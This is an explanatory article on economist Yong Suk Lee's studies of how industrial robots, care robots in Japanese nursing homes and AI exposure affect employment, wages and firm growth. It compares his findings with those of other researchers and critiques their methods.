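# Yong Suk Lee on Robots, AI, Jobs and Open-Source Generative AI

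## Lee's career and the studies of robots and jobs

Yong Suk Lee is an economist at the University of Notre Dame's Keough School of Global Affairs who studies how robots and artificial intelligence (AI) change work. With co-authors, he has estimated how industrial robots affected jobs across the United States, how care robots affected staffing in Japanese nursing homes, and how employment has changed in occupations whose tasks AI could do. In most of his empirical work, he examines whether employers end up wanting fewer or more people when a machine takes over part of a job. He has also co-written position papers on AI governance, including a 2024 case for open-source generative AI (models whose weights, code or data are public to some stated degree).

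Lee came to economics from architecture. His curriculum vitae (Lee, 2024) lists bachelor's and master's degrees in architecture from Seoul National University, two years as a designer and two as a real estate consultant, then a master's in public policy at Duke and a doctorate in economics at Brown (2012). He taught at Williams College until 2014, spent the next seven years at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, and moved to Notre Dame in 2021, where he became an associate professor in 2024. He directs the university's Future of Labor Lab, according to the Keough School of Global Affairs' *Yong Suk Lee* page, and is on leave for the fall 2026 semester.

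### Displacement, complementarity and robot exposure

Displacement is the loss of work when a machine takes over tasks that people did. Complementarity is when a technology makes workers more productive and can raise demand for them. A welding robot can do both. It takes over the welder's task, but if it makes cars cheaper to build, the plant may sell more of them and hire people for tasks the robot can't do.

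Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Boston University put these forces into one equation. In the model of Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, an industry combines many tasks, robots do a share θ of them, and people do the rest. When θ rises, the proportional change in the industry's local demand for labor L is

d ln L = −dθ/(1−θ) + (1/α) · d ln Y − (σ + 1/α − 1) · d ln P

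Here Y is the output of the local economy, P is the price of the industry's product, α is the weight of tasks (as opposed to other capital) in production, and σ measures how readily buyers switch between industries' products. The first term, displacement, is always negative. The second is the productivity effect, in which cheaper production raises output and therefore the demand for people in tasks that robots have not taken over. The third is a composition effect, in which an industry whose prices fall grows at the expense of others.

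If robots' share of an industry's tasks rises from 20 to 24 percent, displacement alone cuts the industry's demand for labor by 0.04/0.80, or 5 percent. With α at two thirds, and ignoring price changes, local output has to grow by about 3.3 percent to offset that. The theory doesn't determine whether output grows by 1 percent or by 6, so economists have to measure whether the net effect is positive or negative. The equation also has no term for work that did not exist before. In *Why Robots and AI May Not Herald a Job Apocalypse* (2020), an article from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Lee said that what will ultimately matter is whether entirely new occupations appear.

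Measuring is awkward because nobody counts robots town by town. The International Federation of Robotics counts them by industry, and economists use each place's mix of industries to work out how strongly robots affect it. That is robot exposure: for every industry, take its share of local jobs, multiply by the growth in robots per thousand workers in that industry, and add up the results. Say robots per thousand workers rise by 10 in car making, by 1 in food production and not at all elsewhere. A zone with 20 percent of its jobs in cars and 10 percent in food scores 0.20 × 10 + 0.10 × 1 = 2.1. A zone with 2 percent in cars and the same 10 percent in food scores 0.3. (The AI exposure scores in Lee's later work attach to occupations, not places.)

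Acemoglu and Restrepo then tested whether employment grew more slowly in the first zone than in the second. They used job shares from before the spread of modern robots so that later layoffs could not distort the score. To filter out problems specific to the United States, they used robot growth in European industries, which were ahead of American ones in adopting robots. On their measure, Pittsburgh, at the 75th percentile, scores about one robot per thousand workers higher than Omaha, at the 25th. The gap between Detroit and West Palm Beach, near the two extremes, is about nine. The car industry accounts for much of that spread.

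### Robots and jobs in the United States

In *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, Chung and Lee (2023) used robot exposure to study 722 commuting zones, the local labor markets where people live and work, across the continental United States from 2005 to 2016. John Chung, an economist at Auburn University, had earned his doctorate at Stanford. They examined five-year intervals so that the effect of robots could vary over time. Greater exposure reduced employment in the earlier intervals and increased it in the more recent ones. Local wages also fell with exposure at first, then gradually recovered and finally rose.

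Most of the turn came from the car industry. Chung and Lee attribute this to digitization and automation raising labor productivity and creating new tasks there. They also found spillovers to other industries, in and outside manufacturing, which may occur through suppliers and spending by people whose incomes rose.

According to Stanford HAI's account of the 2020 draft, one more robot per thousand workers between 2005 and 2010 lowered wages by 6.8 percent and the ratio of employment to working-age population by 3.06 percent, or about 45 factory jobs lost per robot. Between 2011 and 2016, the same increase was associated with a rise of 0.78 percentage points in the employment ratio, or 13 to 14 jobs gained per robot, most of them in manufacturing. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, attributes a slightly wider range, 13 to 16 jobs per robot,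 to the published article.

A rough conversion supports that order of magnitude. If six in ten working-age people have jobs, a rise of 0.78 points means 7.8 more jobs for every thousand working-age people and 0.6 of an extra robot, or 13 jobs per robot. But ITIF gives no dates for its figure, which can only apply to the later years. The early loss per robot in the draft is more than three times the later gain, so "a robot adds 13 to 16 jobs" is a poor summary of 2005 to 2016 as a whole.

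DeStazio (2023), in *Will a robot take my job?*, Notre Dame's press release on the study, lists three sources of higher productivity that could explain why the effect turned: robots taking over tasks and cutting costs, newer robots doing the same tasks better, and new tasks that come with the technology. The second raises output without displacing more workers. Lee emphasizes "cobots", smaller and softer machines that stop when they bump into a person, whereas older robots had to stand apart from workers for safety. He also points to a shortage of manufacturing workers and to local growth in professional services, retail and food. This explanation is plausible, but the part about cobots remains Lee's interpretation because counts of robots by industry don't distinguish cobots from older robots. Lee also told Stanford HAI, "I wouldn't say these technologies ultimately add jobs," and he thought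 that robots in American warehousing and logistics could reduce jobs permanently.

Acemoglu and Restrepo's results are less cheerful.

| Estimate | Years | Effect of one more robot per thousand workers on the employment ratio | Jobs per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Restrepo, local | 1990–2007 | −0.39 points | about −6 |
| Acemoglu and Restrepo, national | 1990–2007 | −0.2 points | about −3.3 |
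| Chung and Lee, 2020 draft, local | 2005–2010 | −3.06 percent | about −45 |
| Chung and Lee, 2020 draft, local | 2011–2016 | +0.78 points | +13 to 14 |

The national loss is smaller than the local one because people elsewhere gain from cheaper goods and share in the profits. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found spillovers to local services, but in the opposite direction. Construction, retail and personal services shrank where robots cut employment and wages.

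The most obvious explanation for the difference is the period studied, since the main samples overlap only from 2005 to 2007. Acemoglu and Restrepo also estimated the effect over longer periods, and it stayed negative for 1990–2014 and for 2000–2014. These results are only weak evidence against a reversal around 2010, because a period that starts in 2000 pools the years of losses with a few years of gains. If the early loss per robot is three times the later gain, the pooled estimate should be negative anyway.

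Industry explains more of the difference between the two studies. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that the car industry was not driving the job losses they measured. When they dropped the ten or so most exposed zones, including Detroit and Lansing, the estimated effect of exposure grew from −0.45 to −0.57. The shift from losses to gains that Chung and Lee found came mainly from the car industry. Both findings can be right, because robots reduced employment across several industries before 2007 and car-making areas did better after 2010. The later gains are therefore weak evidence about robots in plastics or metal products, and weaker still about robots in warehouses.

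The two studies rely on nearly the same identification assumptions, which let a researcher read a correlation as an effect. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026), which Lee co-wrote, describes them as using the same empirical framework. Both assume that no other large shock hit the exposed zones but missed the rest of the country. Acemoglu and Restrepo could make a decent case that this held for 1990–2007, because exposure was unrelated to employment trends from 1970 to 1990, and controlling for Chinese imports and routine jobs barely changed the result. They stopped in 2007 to keep out the Great Recession.

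The recession falls in the middle of the period Chung and Lee study. American car production collapsed in 2008 and 2009 and then recovered, so a measure that depends heavily on car jobs would show losses in the first interval and gains in the last even if robots had no effect, unless the controls fully accounted for the business cycle. Using European robot data would not solve this problem, because the slump hit carmakers on both continents. The early estimate of 45 jobs lost per robot, seven times Acemoglu and Restrepo's, strengthens the suspicion that the recession affected the results. But recovery alone does not explain the new tasks that Chung and Lee report in the car industry. The reversal they find is good evidence that the fortunes of robot-exposed places changed, though it is weaker evidence that robots caused the change.

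### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Studying nursing homes avoids some of these problems because researchers can see which homes have robots. Lee had already published a paper on staffing subsidies in nursing homes with Andrew Foster in 2015. He later studied nursing homes in Japan with Karen Eggleston, a health economist at Stanford, and Toshiaki Iizuka of the University of Tokyo. Japan has a shortage of care workers, and job offers per applicant in care work are about twice the national average.

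Eggleston and colleagues analyzed 857 nursing homes that answered a national survey in 2017. About 26 percent had a robot. Monitoring systems, which alert staff when a resident leaves bed or falls, were the most common (14.9 percent of homes), followed by aids for lifting and moving residents (7.7 percent). Homes with robots had 3 to 8 percent more staff than other homes, but this is weak evidence that robots increased staffing, since homes that buy robots also tend to be larger and to have a human resources manager.

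The researchers looked for an instrument, meaning something that made nursing homes more likely to adopt robots without otherwise affecting their staffing. Starting in 2015, some of Japan's 47 prefectures subsidized care robots, typically paying half the price, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000). As their instrument, the researchers used the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidize in 2017, divided by its number of nursing homes. This ratio ranged from 0 to 1.16 and predicted robot adoption well.

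In the estimates that use the instrument, robot adoption raised the number of care workers by 28 percent, the number of nurses by 39 percent and total employment by about 26 percent. *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, from Stanford's Shorenstein APARC, gives the same figures for the version published in *Health Affairs Review* in August 2026. All of the growth was among non-regular staff, who have flexible and often part-time contracts with fewer benefits. Non-regular care workers roughly doubled from an average of about 12 per home, and non-regular nurses rose by 78 percent from about 2.5. The estimates for regular employees were negative but not statistically significant. About a third of managers called staff retention a problem, and adoption made them less likely to do so.

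However, the survey counted workers and has no data on their hours. Eggleston and colleagues accept that full-time-equivalent staffing may not have changed at all, if homes replaced one full-time worker with two part-timers. Lee made a related point in 2023, when he told CNN that AI at drive-through restaurants could mean fewer jobs or part-time work, according to Notre Dame News' *Yong Suk Lee* page.

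The reliability of the 28 percent estimate depends on how the subsidies were distributed. If prefectures with worse shortages had subsidized more robots, the instrument would also reflect those shortages. The researchers found no notable difference in labor market conditions between prefectures with and without subsidies, and 43 of the 47 had them by 2019, so the differences in 2017 were largely a matter of when prefectures introduced them. The researchers suggest that the simple estimate is lower because homes in tight labor markets are more likely to adopt robots, which would hide the gain in a plain comparison. They may be right, but a dozen extra care workers is a large gain to attribute to what was often a set of bed sensors, and the direction of the result seems more reliable than its size.

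The findings have also shifted between versions. In 2020 Stanford HAI reported no significant effect on head count, only a possible rise in demand for non-regular caregivers. In an earlier version of *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka (2021) found that employment was higher and that monthly wages for regular nurses were lower. They took the lower wages as a sign of lighter work. The 2026 abstract omits the wage result.

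Robots did not affect revenue growth in the nursing homes. A carmaker with lower costs can sell more cars, but Japan's custodial nursing homes are about 97 percent full and the government sets their prices, so they have little room to grow. Any benefit from robots has to appear in the work itself or in the care.

The 2017 data offer only a hint about quality of care, in the higher number of nurses per resident. A separate study, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2025), provides better evidence. Lee and colleagues ran their own surveys and followed homes over time, recording which robots they used and for which tasks. Employment and retention also rose with adoption in this study, most clearly for non-regular care workers and monitoring robots. As robots took a larger share of particular tasks, staff moved toward what the study calls "human touch" tasks. Homes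 with robots restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers, the sores that come from lying too long in one position. Productivity and revenue were each about 2 percent higher, according to ITIF's *Robot adoption in nursing homes is positively correlated with productivity* (2024).

The one bad sign was that mobility robots, which help residents move around, were associated with more falls. Lee and colleagues suggest that frail people can get hurt when they try to move more with new equipment. All of these results are correlations. The surveys ran between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic. The researchers controlled for local COVID conditions but had no subsidy instrument for the quality results.

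Workers, who do the night shifts, may see less benefit in monitoring robots than managers do. When Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 managers in January 2020, 72 percent agreed that the robots relieve workers' mental stress. In a Japanese government survey that they cite, 42 percent of workers who had used such robots said the robots reduced their psychological burden. The two surveys asked different questions, so the gap is only suggestive.

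### Industrial robots in South Korea

South Korea would be a natural place for Lee to test all this, since in 2015 it had more industrial robots per worker than any other country. But neither his 2024 curriculum vitae nor the publication list in EconPapers' *Details about Yong Suk Lee* includes a study of South Korea's robots.

At Stanford, Lee planned a study of Korean manufacturing plants with Charles Eesley and Changkeun Lee, which Stanford's Shorenstein APARC describes in *Digital Technologies and the Labor Market*. The study concerned a "smart factory" policy that the Korean government launched in 2014 to help small and medium-sized firms adopt robotics and data analytics. The researchers meant to compare plants that had received support with plants still waiting for it, using a survey designed with the Korea Development Institute and linked to official data on production and labor.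 The project page lists a paper by Yong Suk Lee and Changkeun Lee on automation and "smartification", but Eggleston and colleagues cited it in 2026 as an unpublished manuscript from 2020, and no published results have followed.

Other researchers have filled part of the gap. Asia Business Daily's *Companies Reduced Employment by 2% Due to Robot Adoption* covers a study of 8,771 Korean companies with at least 50 regular employees, in which robot adoption was associated with 2 percent lower employment. In *The Labor Market Impact of Digital Technologies*, Aum and Shin (2025) compared Korean regions by their exposure to technology, much as the American studies did. They write that the earlier wave of robots mainly hurt low-skill men in manufacturing. Newer digital technologies, including AI, had their clearest negative effects on high-skill workers and women, particularly in services outside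 information technology.

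## AI exposure and employment in the United States

Lee's main study of AI and jobs exists in two versions with different results. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), Lee and Jacob Dominski, of Notre Dame's Institute for Ethics and the Common Good, found that employment had fallen in the occupations where AI's abilities had grown most. In November 2026, they and Tyler Boes published a rewritten version with a new measure of exposure and another year of data. They now find no significant change in total employment, but a drop of about 8 percent in the number of workers under 30 for each one-standard-deviation increase in exposure (about 12 points on a 100-point scale).

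### How the exposure score works

AI exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Dominski, Boes and Lee score every occupation at four stages of the technology:

1. Machine learning before generative AI, which could classify, forecast and read scanned text
2. Chatbots
3. Reasoning models, which can work through long problems
4. AI agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision

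They start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes the tasks in each occupation. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, split its 19,281 tasks into 99,157 subtasks and estimated how much of the task's time each one takes. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) then rated every subtask at every stage on three questions:

- A: What percentage of the time could AI save?
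- B: Could AI complete the subtask alone to a professional standard?
- C: Do people keep a durable advantage in it?

B and C are yes-or-no answers, which turn into percentages when the researchers average the subtasks by time. The exposure of the whole task is

E = (A + B + (100 − C)) / 3

The formula subtracts C from 100 because a human advantage lowers exposure. If AI could save 60 percent of the time on a task and complete 40 percent of it alone, while people keep an advantage in 30 percent, then E = (60 + 40 + (100 − 30))/3 = 56.7.

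Claude judged that reasoning models could not complete any part of preparing a tax return alone, but that agents could complete 80 percent of the task, everything except talking to the client and authorizing the return. The task's average score across the three models rises from 16.5 at the first stage to 51.4 with reasoning models and 69.2 with agents. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by how relevant each task is to the job. Across the workforce, the average score rises from 12.4 at the first stage to 44.9 at the last.

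The three models rated tasks using instructions that describe what AI can and can't do at each stage. The instructions state that AI cannot complete physical subtasks at any stage, which is partly why manual jobs score low. The models rank tasks similarly, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, but this agreement doesn't establish that the scores are right, because all three used the same descriptions.

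Comparing the score with workers' use of AI is a better check. The researchers did this for 141 occupations, using a survey that asked workers about generative AI between August 2025 and May 2026. In occupations where exposure had risen by one standard deviation more, the share of workers using AI was 15.9 percentage points higher. The rise in exposure explained about half of the variation in use between occupations. That is a respectable result for a score built from job descriptions, but an older measure by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, based on GPT-4 ratings from March 2023, predicts use about as well.

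### Comparing occupations over three years

The employment data come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), the monthly household survey behind the official US unemployment rate. Dominski, Boes and Lee compare the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026 in 451 occupations. In simplified form, they estimate

ΔY = β · ΔE + γ · X + period effect + error

ΔY is an occupation's three-year change in an outcome such as employment. ΔE is its rise in exposure from the first stage to the fourth, in standard deviations, and β is the coefficient of interest. X is a set of twelve controls for the makeup of the occupation's workforce in 2023, including sex, age, race and education. The regression therefore compares occupations that employ similar people but differ in how far AI's abilities have advanced on their tasks.

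The study's CPS data go back to 2017, so the researchers could run the same regression as a placebo test on the change between two periods before ChatGPT existed, late 2018 to 2019 and late 2021 to 2022. If exposed occupations had already been losing workers, β would be negative in this test too. In a second design, the researchers followed each occupation through every quarter from 2023 to mid-2026 and raised its exposure score as each new stage arrived.

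The table gives the estimates per standard deviation of exposure, with standard errors in parentheses. An estimate is conventionally considered statistically significant if it is at least about twice its standard error. For estimates of this size, log points are close to percentages.

| Outcome | Three years to 2026 | Placebo | Every quarter, 2023–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total employment (log points) | −1.89 (1.45) | 0.49 (1.25) | −0.60 (1.35) |
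| Unemployment rate (percentage points) | 0.16 (0.12) | −0.02 (0.11) | 0.09 (0.13) |
| Weekly hours in main job | 0.20 (0.09) | −0.08 (0.07) | 0.01 (0.08) |
| Real hourly earnings (log points) | 1.94 (0.80) | 0.69 (0.61) | −0.12 (0.73) |
| Part-time share (percentage points) | −0.74 (0.25) | 0.00 (0.20) | −0.78 (0.28) |
| Workers under 30 (log points) | −8.20 | −0.70 (2.06) | −5.05 (2.11) |

Close variants of the regression for workers under 30 have standard errors of about 2, so the estimate of −8.20 is about four standard errors below zero. The unemployment result is less certain than it appears in the table, because when the researchers average the data over six months to reduce noise, unemployment rises significantly in exposed occupations, by 0.29 points (0.13). Earnings rose mostly because of which workers remained in these jobs, since workers with given characteristics were not paid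 more.

### Which workers and which jobs

The drop is steeper among people under 30 without a bachelor's degree, at −9.80 log points (2.58). It is concentrated in office and administrative support, especially customer service. Computer and mathematical occupations, where AI's abilities advanced the most, account for only 2 percent of the estimate. Part of the estimate also reflects the comparison group, because employment among young people held up in health care and other in-person services that AI has barely affected.

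Unemployment did not rise among young workers in the exposed occupations, which suggests that employers hired fewer of them rather than laying more off. The same occupations added full-time jobs for college graduates aged 30 to 49, who also worked longer hours. AI appears to have displaced beginners while complementing experienced graduates, a pattern that also explains how total employment could stay flat. Workers under 30 hold about a quarter of the jobs, so an 8 percent drop among them lowers the total by about 2 percent, which is too small to distinguish from zero in the CPS.

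In the quarterly design, unemployment among people aged 50 to 64 rises by 0.49 points (0.17) per standard deviation of exposure, and their working week shortens by 0.36 hours (0.12). These results don't fit well with the idea that AI hurts only inexperienced workers.

### Whether AI caused the decline

Dominski, Boes and Lee do not claim that AI caused the changes in employment. The Current Population Survey doesn't record which tasks people perform or whether their employer has adopted AI, so the researchers can only rule out other explanations one at a time.

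Remote work is the most serious alternative explanation. It makes inexperienced people more expensive to train, so employers have a reason to hire fewer of them, and many of the jobs exposed to AI can be done from home. Natalia Emanuel and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the rise in unemployment among young graduates to remote work. Controlling for the change in remote work since 2023 barely changes the CPS estimate, which becomes −7.60 (1.99). Controlling for how common remote work already was in 2023 shrinks it to −5.67 (2.69). The strictest version, which uses the share of hours worked remotely, gives −4.42 (2.71), which is no longer statistically significant.

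Remote work can therefore account for up to about half of the decline. Some of that share could be AI's own effect, since the same desk jobs can be done remotely and are exposed to AI, and the controls overlap with AI exposure. A survey of this size probably cannot separate the two effects.

The slump in technology hiring, which began just as ChatGPT came out in late 2022, is much easier to dismiss as an explanation for the decline. Without computer and mathematical occupations, the estimate is −8.45 (2.00), slightly larger than before. Differences between industries account for about a fifth of the decline. The estimate is −9.72 (3.27) when the researchers compare occupations only within the same broad group, such as one clerical job with another, so the decline doesn't depend on comparing office work with manual work.

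The models that rated the tasks ran in 2026, so their ratings could reflect news about which jobs were shrinking. But the measure GPT-4 produced in March 2023 gives a decline of 10.30 log points (2.28), so hindsight is an unlikely explanation.

The size of the decline is less certain than its direction. The estimate is 3 to 5 percent in comparisons that end in 2025 and in the quarterly design. The 8 percent estimate depends on the first two quarters of 2026, the only quarters in the data from the era of AI agents. The larger estimate could mean that the effect is growing, or that those two quarters happened to be bad.

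### Payroll records and the dispute over young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses a much larger sample, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at firms that use the payroll company ADP. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). There was no comparable gap for experienced workers and no sign of widespread job loss.

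The 19 percent and 8 percent declines are similar in size when put on a comparable scale. In the CPS study, exposure rose by 31 points more in the top quarter of occupations than in the bottom quarter, or about 2.6 standard deviations. At 8.2 log points per standard deviation, that implies a gap of roughly 19 percent between the two groups. The quarterly estimate of 5.05 log points implies a gap of about 12 percent. The conversion is rough because the two studies use different age groups and exposure measures.

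The payroll records also support a decline driven by hiring. Young people in exposed jobs were no more likely than others to leave or lose them, but the rate at which firms hired them fell behind. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also separated occupations by how people use Anthropic's Claude for their tasks. Employment of young workers fell by about 10 percent per standard deviation where people mostly hand tasks over to the model. Where people mostly use it to assist their own work, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. This is the most direct evidence so far that AI both displaces and complements workers, though it is still a correlation.

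Controlling for remote work narrows the payroll gap only a little. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates narrows it more, from 18 percentage points to 9 between the most and least exposed fifths, and the remaining gap is borderline statistically significant. A weak job market for graduates could therefore explain some of the result, but it can't easily explain all of it, because the payroll data show a similar split among jobs that don't require a degree, and the CPS decline is steepest among young people without one.

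The pandemic is harder to rule out as an explanation. In the payroll records, employment of young workers in exposed occupations rose sharply relative to other jobs until mid-2020, then fell back to its earlier level by late 2022. This weakens the CPS placebo test, which compares the years before and after that rise and fall and would give a result near zero however large they were. But the decline continued for more than three years after it had erased the earlier gain, which is evidence for an AI effect.

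Brynjolfsson and colleagues also checked their results against the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey than the CPS. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the ADP payroll data but only 2 in the survey, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The results are similar for professional, information and financial services and differ mainly for education, health and public administration. ADP's clients also tend to be larger firms, and young people may have found jobs at smaller ones. The 19 percent gap is therefore a poor estimate for the country as a whole. The CPS is nationally representative, but its sample is small. It includes only 30 to 63 customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 in a typical month, which is one reason to prefer the broader group of people under 30.

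Some researchers find no effect. In *The Broken Ladder* (2026), Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler used online professional profiles and job postings and found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring fell to about zero once they controlled for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied this method as closely as they could to payroll records and still found a decline, so the disagreement probably comes from the data. Outside the United States, Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen also found no effect on young workers in their 2026 working paper, *AI Has Not Impacted the Youth Labor Market in Finland*. AI is used worldwide, so its effects should also appear in Finland unless firms there adopted it more slowly or found it harder to change whom they hire.

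### What changed from the July 2025 version

In July 2025, Dominski and Lee reported lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours in occupations whose AI exposure had risen more. They suggested that 2025 might be the start of more visible disruption. They also found larger losses in jobs that rely heavily on analysis and problem-solving, whereas the November decline is mostly in clerical jobs. Almost every part of the method has changed since July.

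| | July 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | CPS from 2020 to March 2025, 513 occupations | CPS from 2017 to June 2026, 451 occupations with consistent codes |
| Periods compared | October 2022–March 2023 and October 2024–March 2025 | First half of 2023 and first half of 2026, plus a placebo |
| Score | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet estimated the share of each task AI could do | Three newer models gave three ratings to each subtask |
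| Rise in exposure | From early machine learning to chatbots that handle images | From early machine learning to agents |
| Controls | Workforce makeup and type of task | Workforce makeup |
| Weights | Number of survey respondents | Employment at the start |

The main text of the November version doesn't mention the July results or explain why they changed. This omission matters because people had already cited the earlier findings, and with so many changes at once, an outsider can't tell which one altered the results.

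In the November estimates, the working week before 2025 was 0.25 hours shorter (0.12) per standard deviation of exposure, and this gap faded afterwards, so the July finding on hours may have been right for its period. The six-month comparison that shows higher unemployment uses the same starting months as the July version, October 2022 to March 2023. The July claim that exposed occupations were losing jobs overall has the least support, because the November estimate for total employment in the years before 2025 is −0.51 (1.74). The decline in customer service work, which Dominski and Lee had picked out as a case study, has held up.

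### Predicting AI's effect on labor

A finding about working hours that fades within a year shows why forecasting is difficult. *Position: Predicting AI's Impact on Labor Is a Core Machine Learning Problem*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), argues that machine learning researchers should treat such forecasts as part of their own field, not only as a social or ethical question, because they combine several problems the field already studies. The relationships being predicted change over time, the future differs from a model's training data, and people react to both the technology and forecasts about it. For instance, if students avoid customer service because they expect AI to take it over, the number of young workers there falls whether or not the forecast was right.

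The paper covers forecasts for tasks, workflows, employment, wages and inequality over different time horizons, and proposes a research agenda that draws on economics, management and machine learning. It treats AI's abilities as only one input, alongside adoption, organizational change, and political and economic responses. This framing is sensible, and better methods could help update exposure scores, which cost Dominski, Boes and Lee only about $520 in model fees. But the CPS study has too little data on which employers use AI and for what, and a better forecasting model would need that data too.

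## AI adoption by firms and managers, and policy for workers

Exposure scores measure what AI could do, but adoption, the actual use of a technology by workers or firms, depends on employers. A firm that adopts AI may not produce more at first. A retailer that buys a program to forecast demand still has to gather its sales records into one database, rent computing power to process them, find people who can run the system, and change how its shops order stock. Complementary investment is the spending on data systems, computing, research and reorganization that a firm needs before it benefits from AI.

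Official statistics can exaggerate the delay between adopting AI and becoming more productive. Suppose a firm with 100 employees moves five of them from sales to organizing its data, and sales fall by 5 percent. Measured productivity drops, because statisticians count the lost sales but not the new data system. When the system later raises sales, productivity seems to jump, because statisticians never counted the system as an investment. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Economists have described similar delays with electricity and computers.

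### AI and revenue growth at South Korean ventures

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *When does AI pay off?*, looked for such a delay among high-tech ventures in South Korea. Lee's co-authors were Taekyun Kim and Wonjoon Kim of the Korean university KAIST and Sukwoong Choi of MIT. In 2019 they surveyed 1,248 companies that a government ministry had picked at random, and 300 replied. They matched the answers to official revenue records and kept the 160 firms that were founded by 2015 and had complete data. About a quarter of these were software firms.

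Respondents rated how much their firm used three technologies in making or developing its products: language processing (such as chatbots), computer vision, and machine learning for recommendations and predictions. The scale had six levels: no adoption, testing, 0–5 percent, 5–25 percent, 25–50 percent, and 50 percent or more. A firm's adoption intensity is its highest rating on any of the three, so a firm that uses only computer vision, at 30 percent, falls in the 25–50 percent group.

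The table shows how much faster revenue grew at firms at each step than at firms with no AI, in log points, with standard errors in parentheses. The regressions control for the firm's age, size, valuation, industry and region, and for its owner's age and experience, among other things. The numbers of firms are calculated from the averages and standard errors that Lee and colleagues report.

| AI adoption | Firms | All firms | Firms with databases and cloud computing | Firms without them |
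|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | 13 | 0.04 (0.15) | 0.03 (0.42) | 0.15 (0.19) |
| 0–5% | 5 | −0.02 (0.19) | −0.19 (0.45) | 0.41 (0.39) |
| 5–25% | 19 | −0.05 (0.15) | −0.07 (0.23) | −0.17 (0.29) |
| 25–50% | 28 | 0.68 (0.15) | 0.93 (0.25) | 0.33 (0.20) |
| 50% or more | 21 | 0.84 (0.19) | 1.05 (0.33) | 0.09 (0.29) |

Firms below 25 percent grew no faster than firms without AI, while those above it grew much faster. But 25 percent is where one of the questionnaire's brackets begins, so the gains could start at 15 percent or at 35. With 19 firms in the bracket below, the data can't show where. In an article for MIT Sloan, Eastwood explained the threshold as using a quarter of the AI tools available to a firm, but the survey asked how far a firm used each technology in its own production and development.

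The size of the gain is also hard to interpret. The paper defines growth as an annual rate, and the sample average is 1.46 log points, which would mean that revenue more than quadrupled every year. In the regression equation, the same variable is the change from 2015 to 2019, which would mean about 44 percent growth a year and seems more plausible. The firms' ages are inconsistent too. Firms founded by 2015 should have been at least four years old in 2019, but the reported average age is 3.6 years and the youngest firm is one. The contrast between heavy and light adopters is large enough to hold despite some inconsistency of this kind, but the percentages are too unreliable to quote.

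Heavy AI adoption was associated with faster growth mainly at the 83 firms that had invested in databases and cloud computing. When Lee and colleagues tested the difference directly, the extra growth associated with adoption of 25 percent or more was 0.64 log points larger at these firms (standard error 0.18). The difference was greatest for machine learning and not significant for language processing. It is not clear how they divided the firms. The reported shares imply that 95 firms used databases and 81 used cloud computing, so the group of 83 is too large to be the firms that used both and too small to be the firms that used at least one.

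They also asked whether a firm developed its technology internally or with outside partners such as universities. In-house research might suit AI better because a firm's data are often private and its algorithms are easy to copy and hard to patent. The evidence for this is weaker. The estimates for heavy adopters were similar in both groups (0.81 and 0.67 for the 25–50 percent bracket), but only 60 firms favored outside partners, so the estimate for that group is far too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A direct test does favor internal research, by 0.40 log points (0.17).

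This kind of survey cannot show that AI caused the growth. Lee and colleagues observed adoption once, in 2019, and assumed it had been zero in 2015, so they can't tell whether a firm grew after adopting AI or adopted AI because it was growing and could afford to. Comparing changes in revenue removes fixed differences in firm size, but not differences in how well managers spot opportunities. The researchers also dropped 14 ventures that had closed, and if any of those had spent heavily on AI, the sample overstates the rewards. They inferred the delay by comparing firms at different levels of adoption, and did not follow any firm as it adopted more AI.

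Reverse causation is a risk, since growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI. *Proactively Developing & Assisting the Workforce in the Age of AI*, a 2025 white paper on labor policy by Lee, Soroushian and colleagues, cites research in which firms that adopted advanced technologies were already larger and growing faster. A Canadian study it cites found no evidence that AI raised overall productivity. Another study, by Tania Babina and colleagues, used résumés and job postings to track firms' AI investment and found that sales and employment rose with it. The Korean results fit the idea that limited AI use has little effect, but they cover 160 young firms before generative AI, and a chatbot subscription in 2026 needs less preparation than a computer vision system did in 2019.

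### How managers respond to news about AI

Managers also influence how much a firm uses AI, regardless of what its executives want. *Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski et al., 2025) examines how information about the technology changes managers' plans. Dominski and Lee wrote it with Cassandra Merritt, also of Notre Dame, and Christopher Hoy of the University of Melbourne and the World Bank. In November 2025 they used the online panel Prolific to recruit about 2,000 people who supervise at least one employee, half in the United States and half in the United Kingdom.

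More than 70 percent of these managers already felt positive about AI, and about three-quarters said their teams used it at least weekly. More than half expected it to make workers more productive, while 13 percent expected it to displace them.

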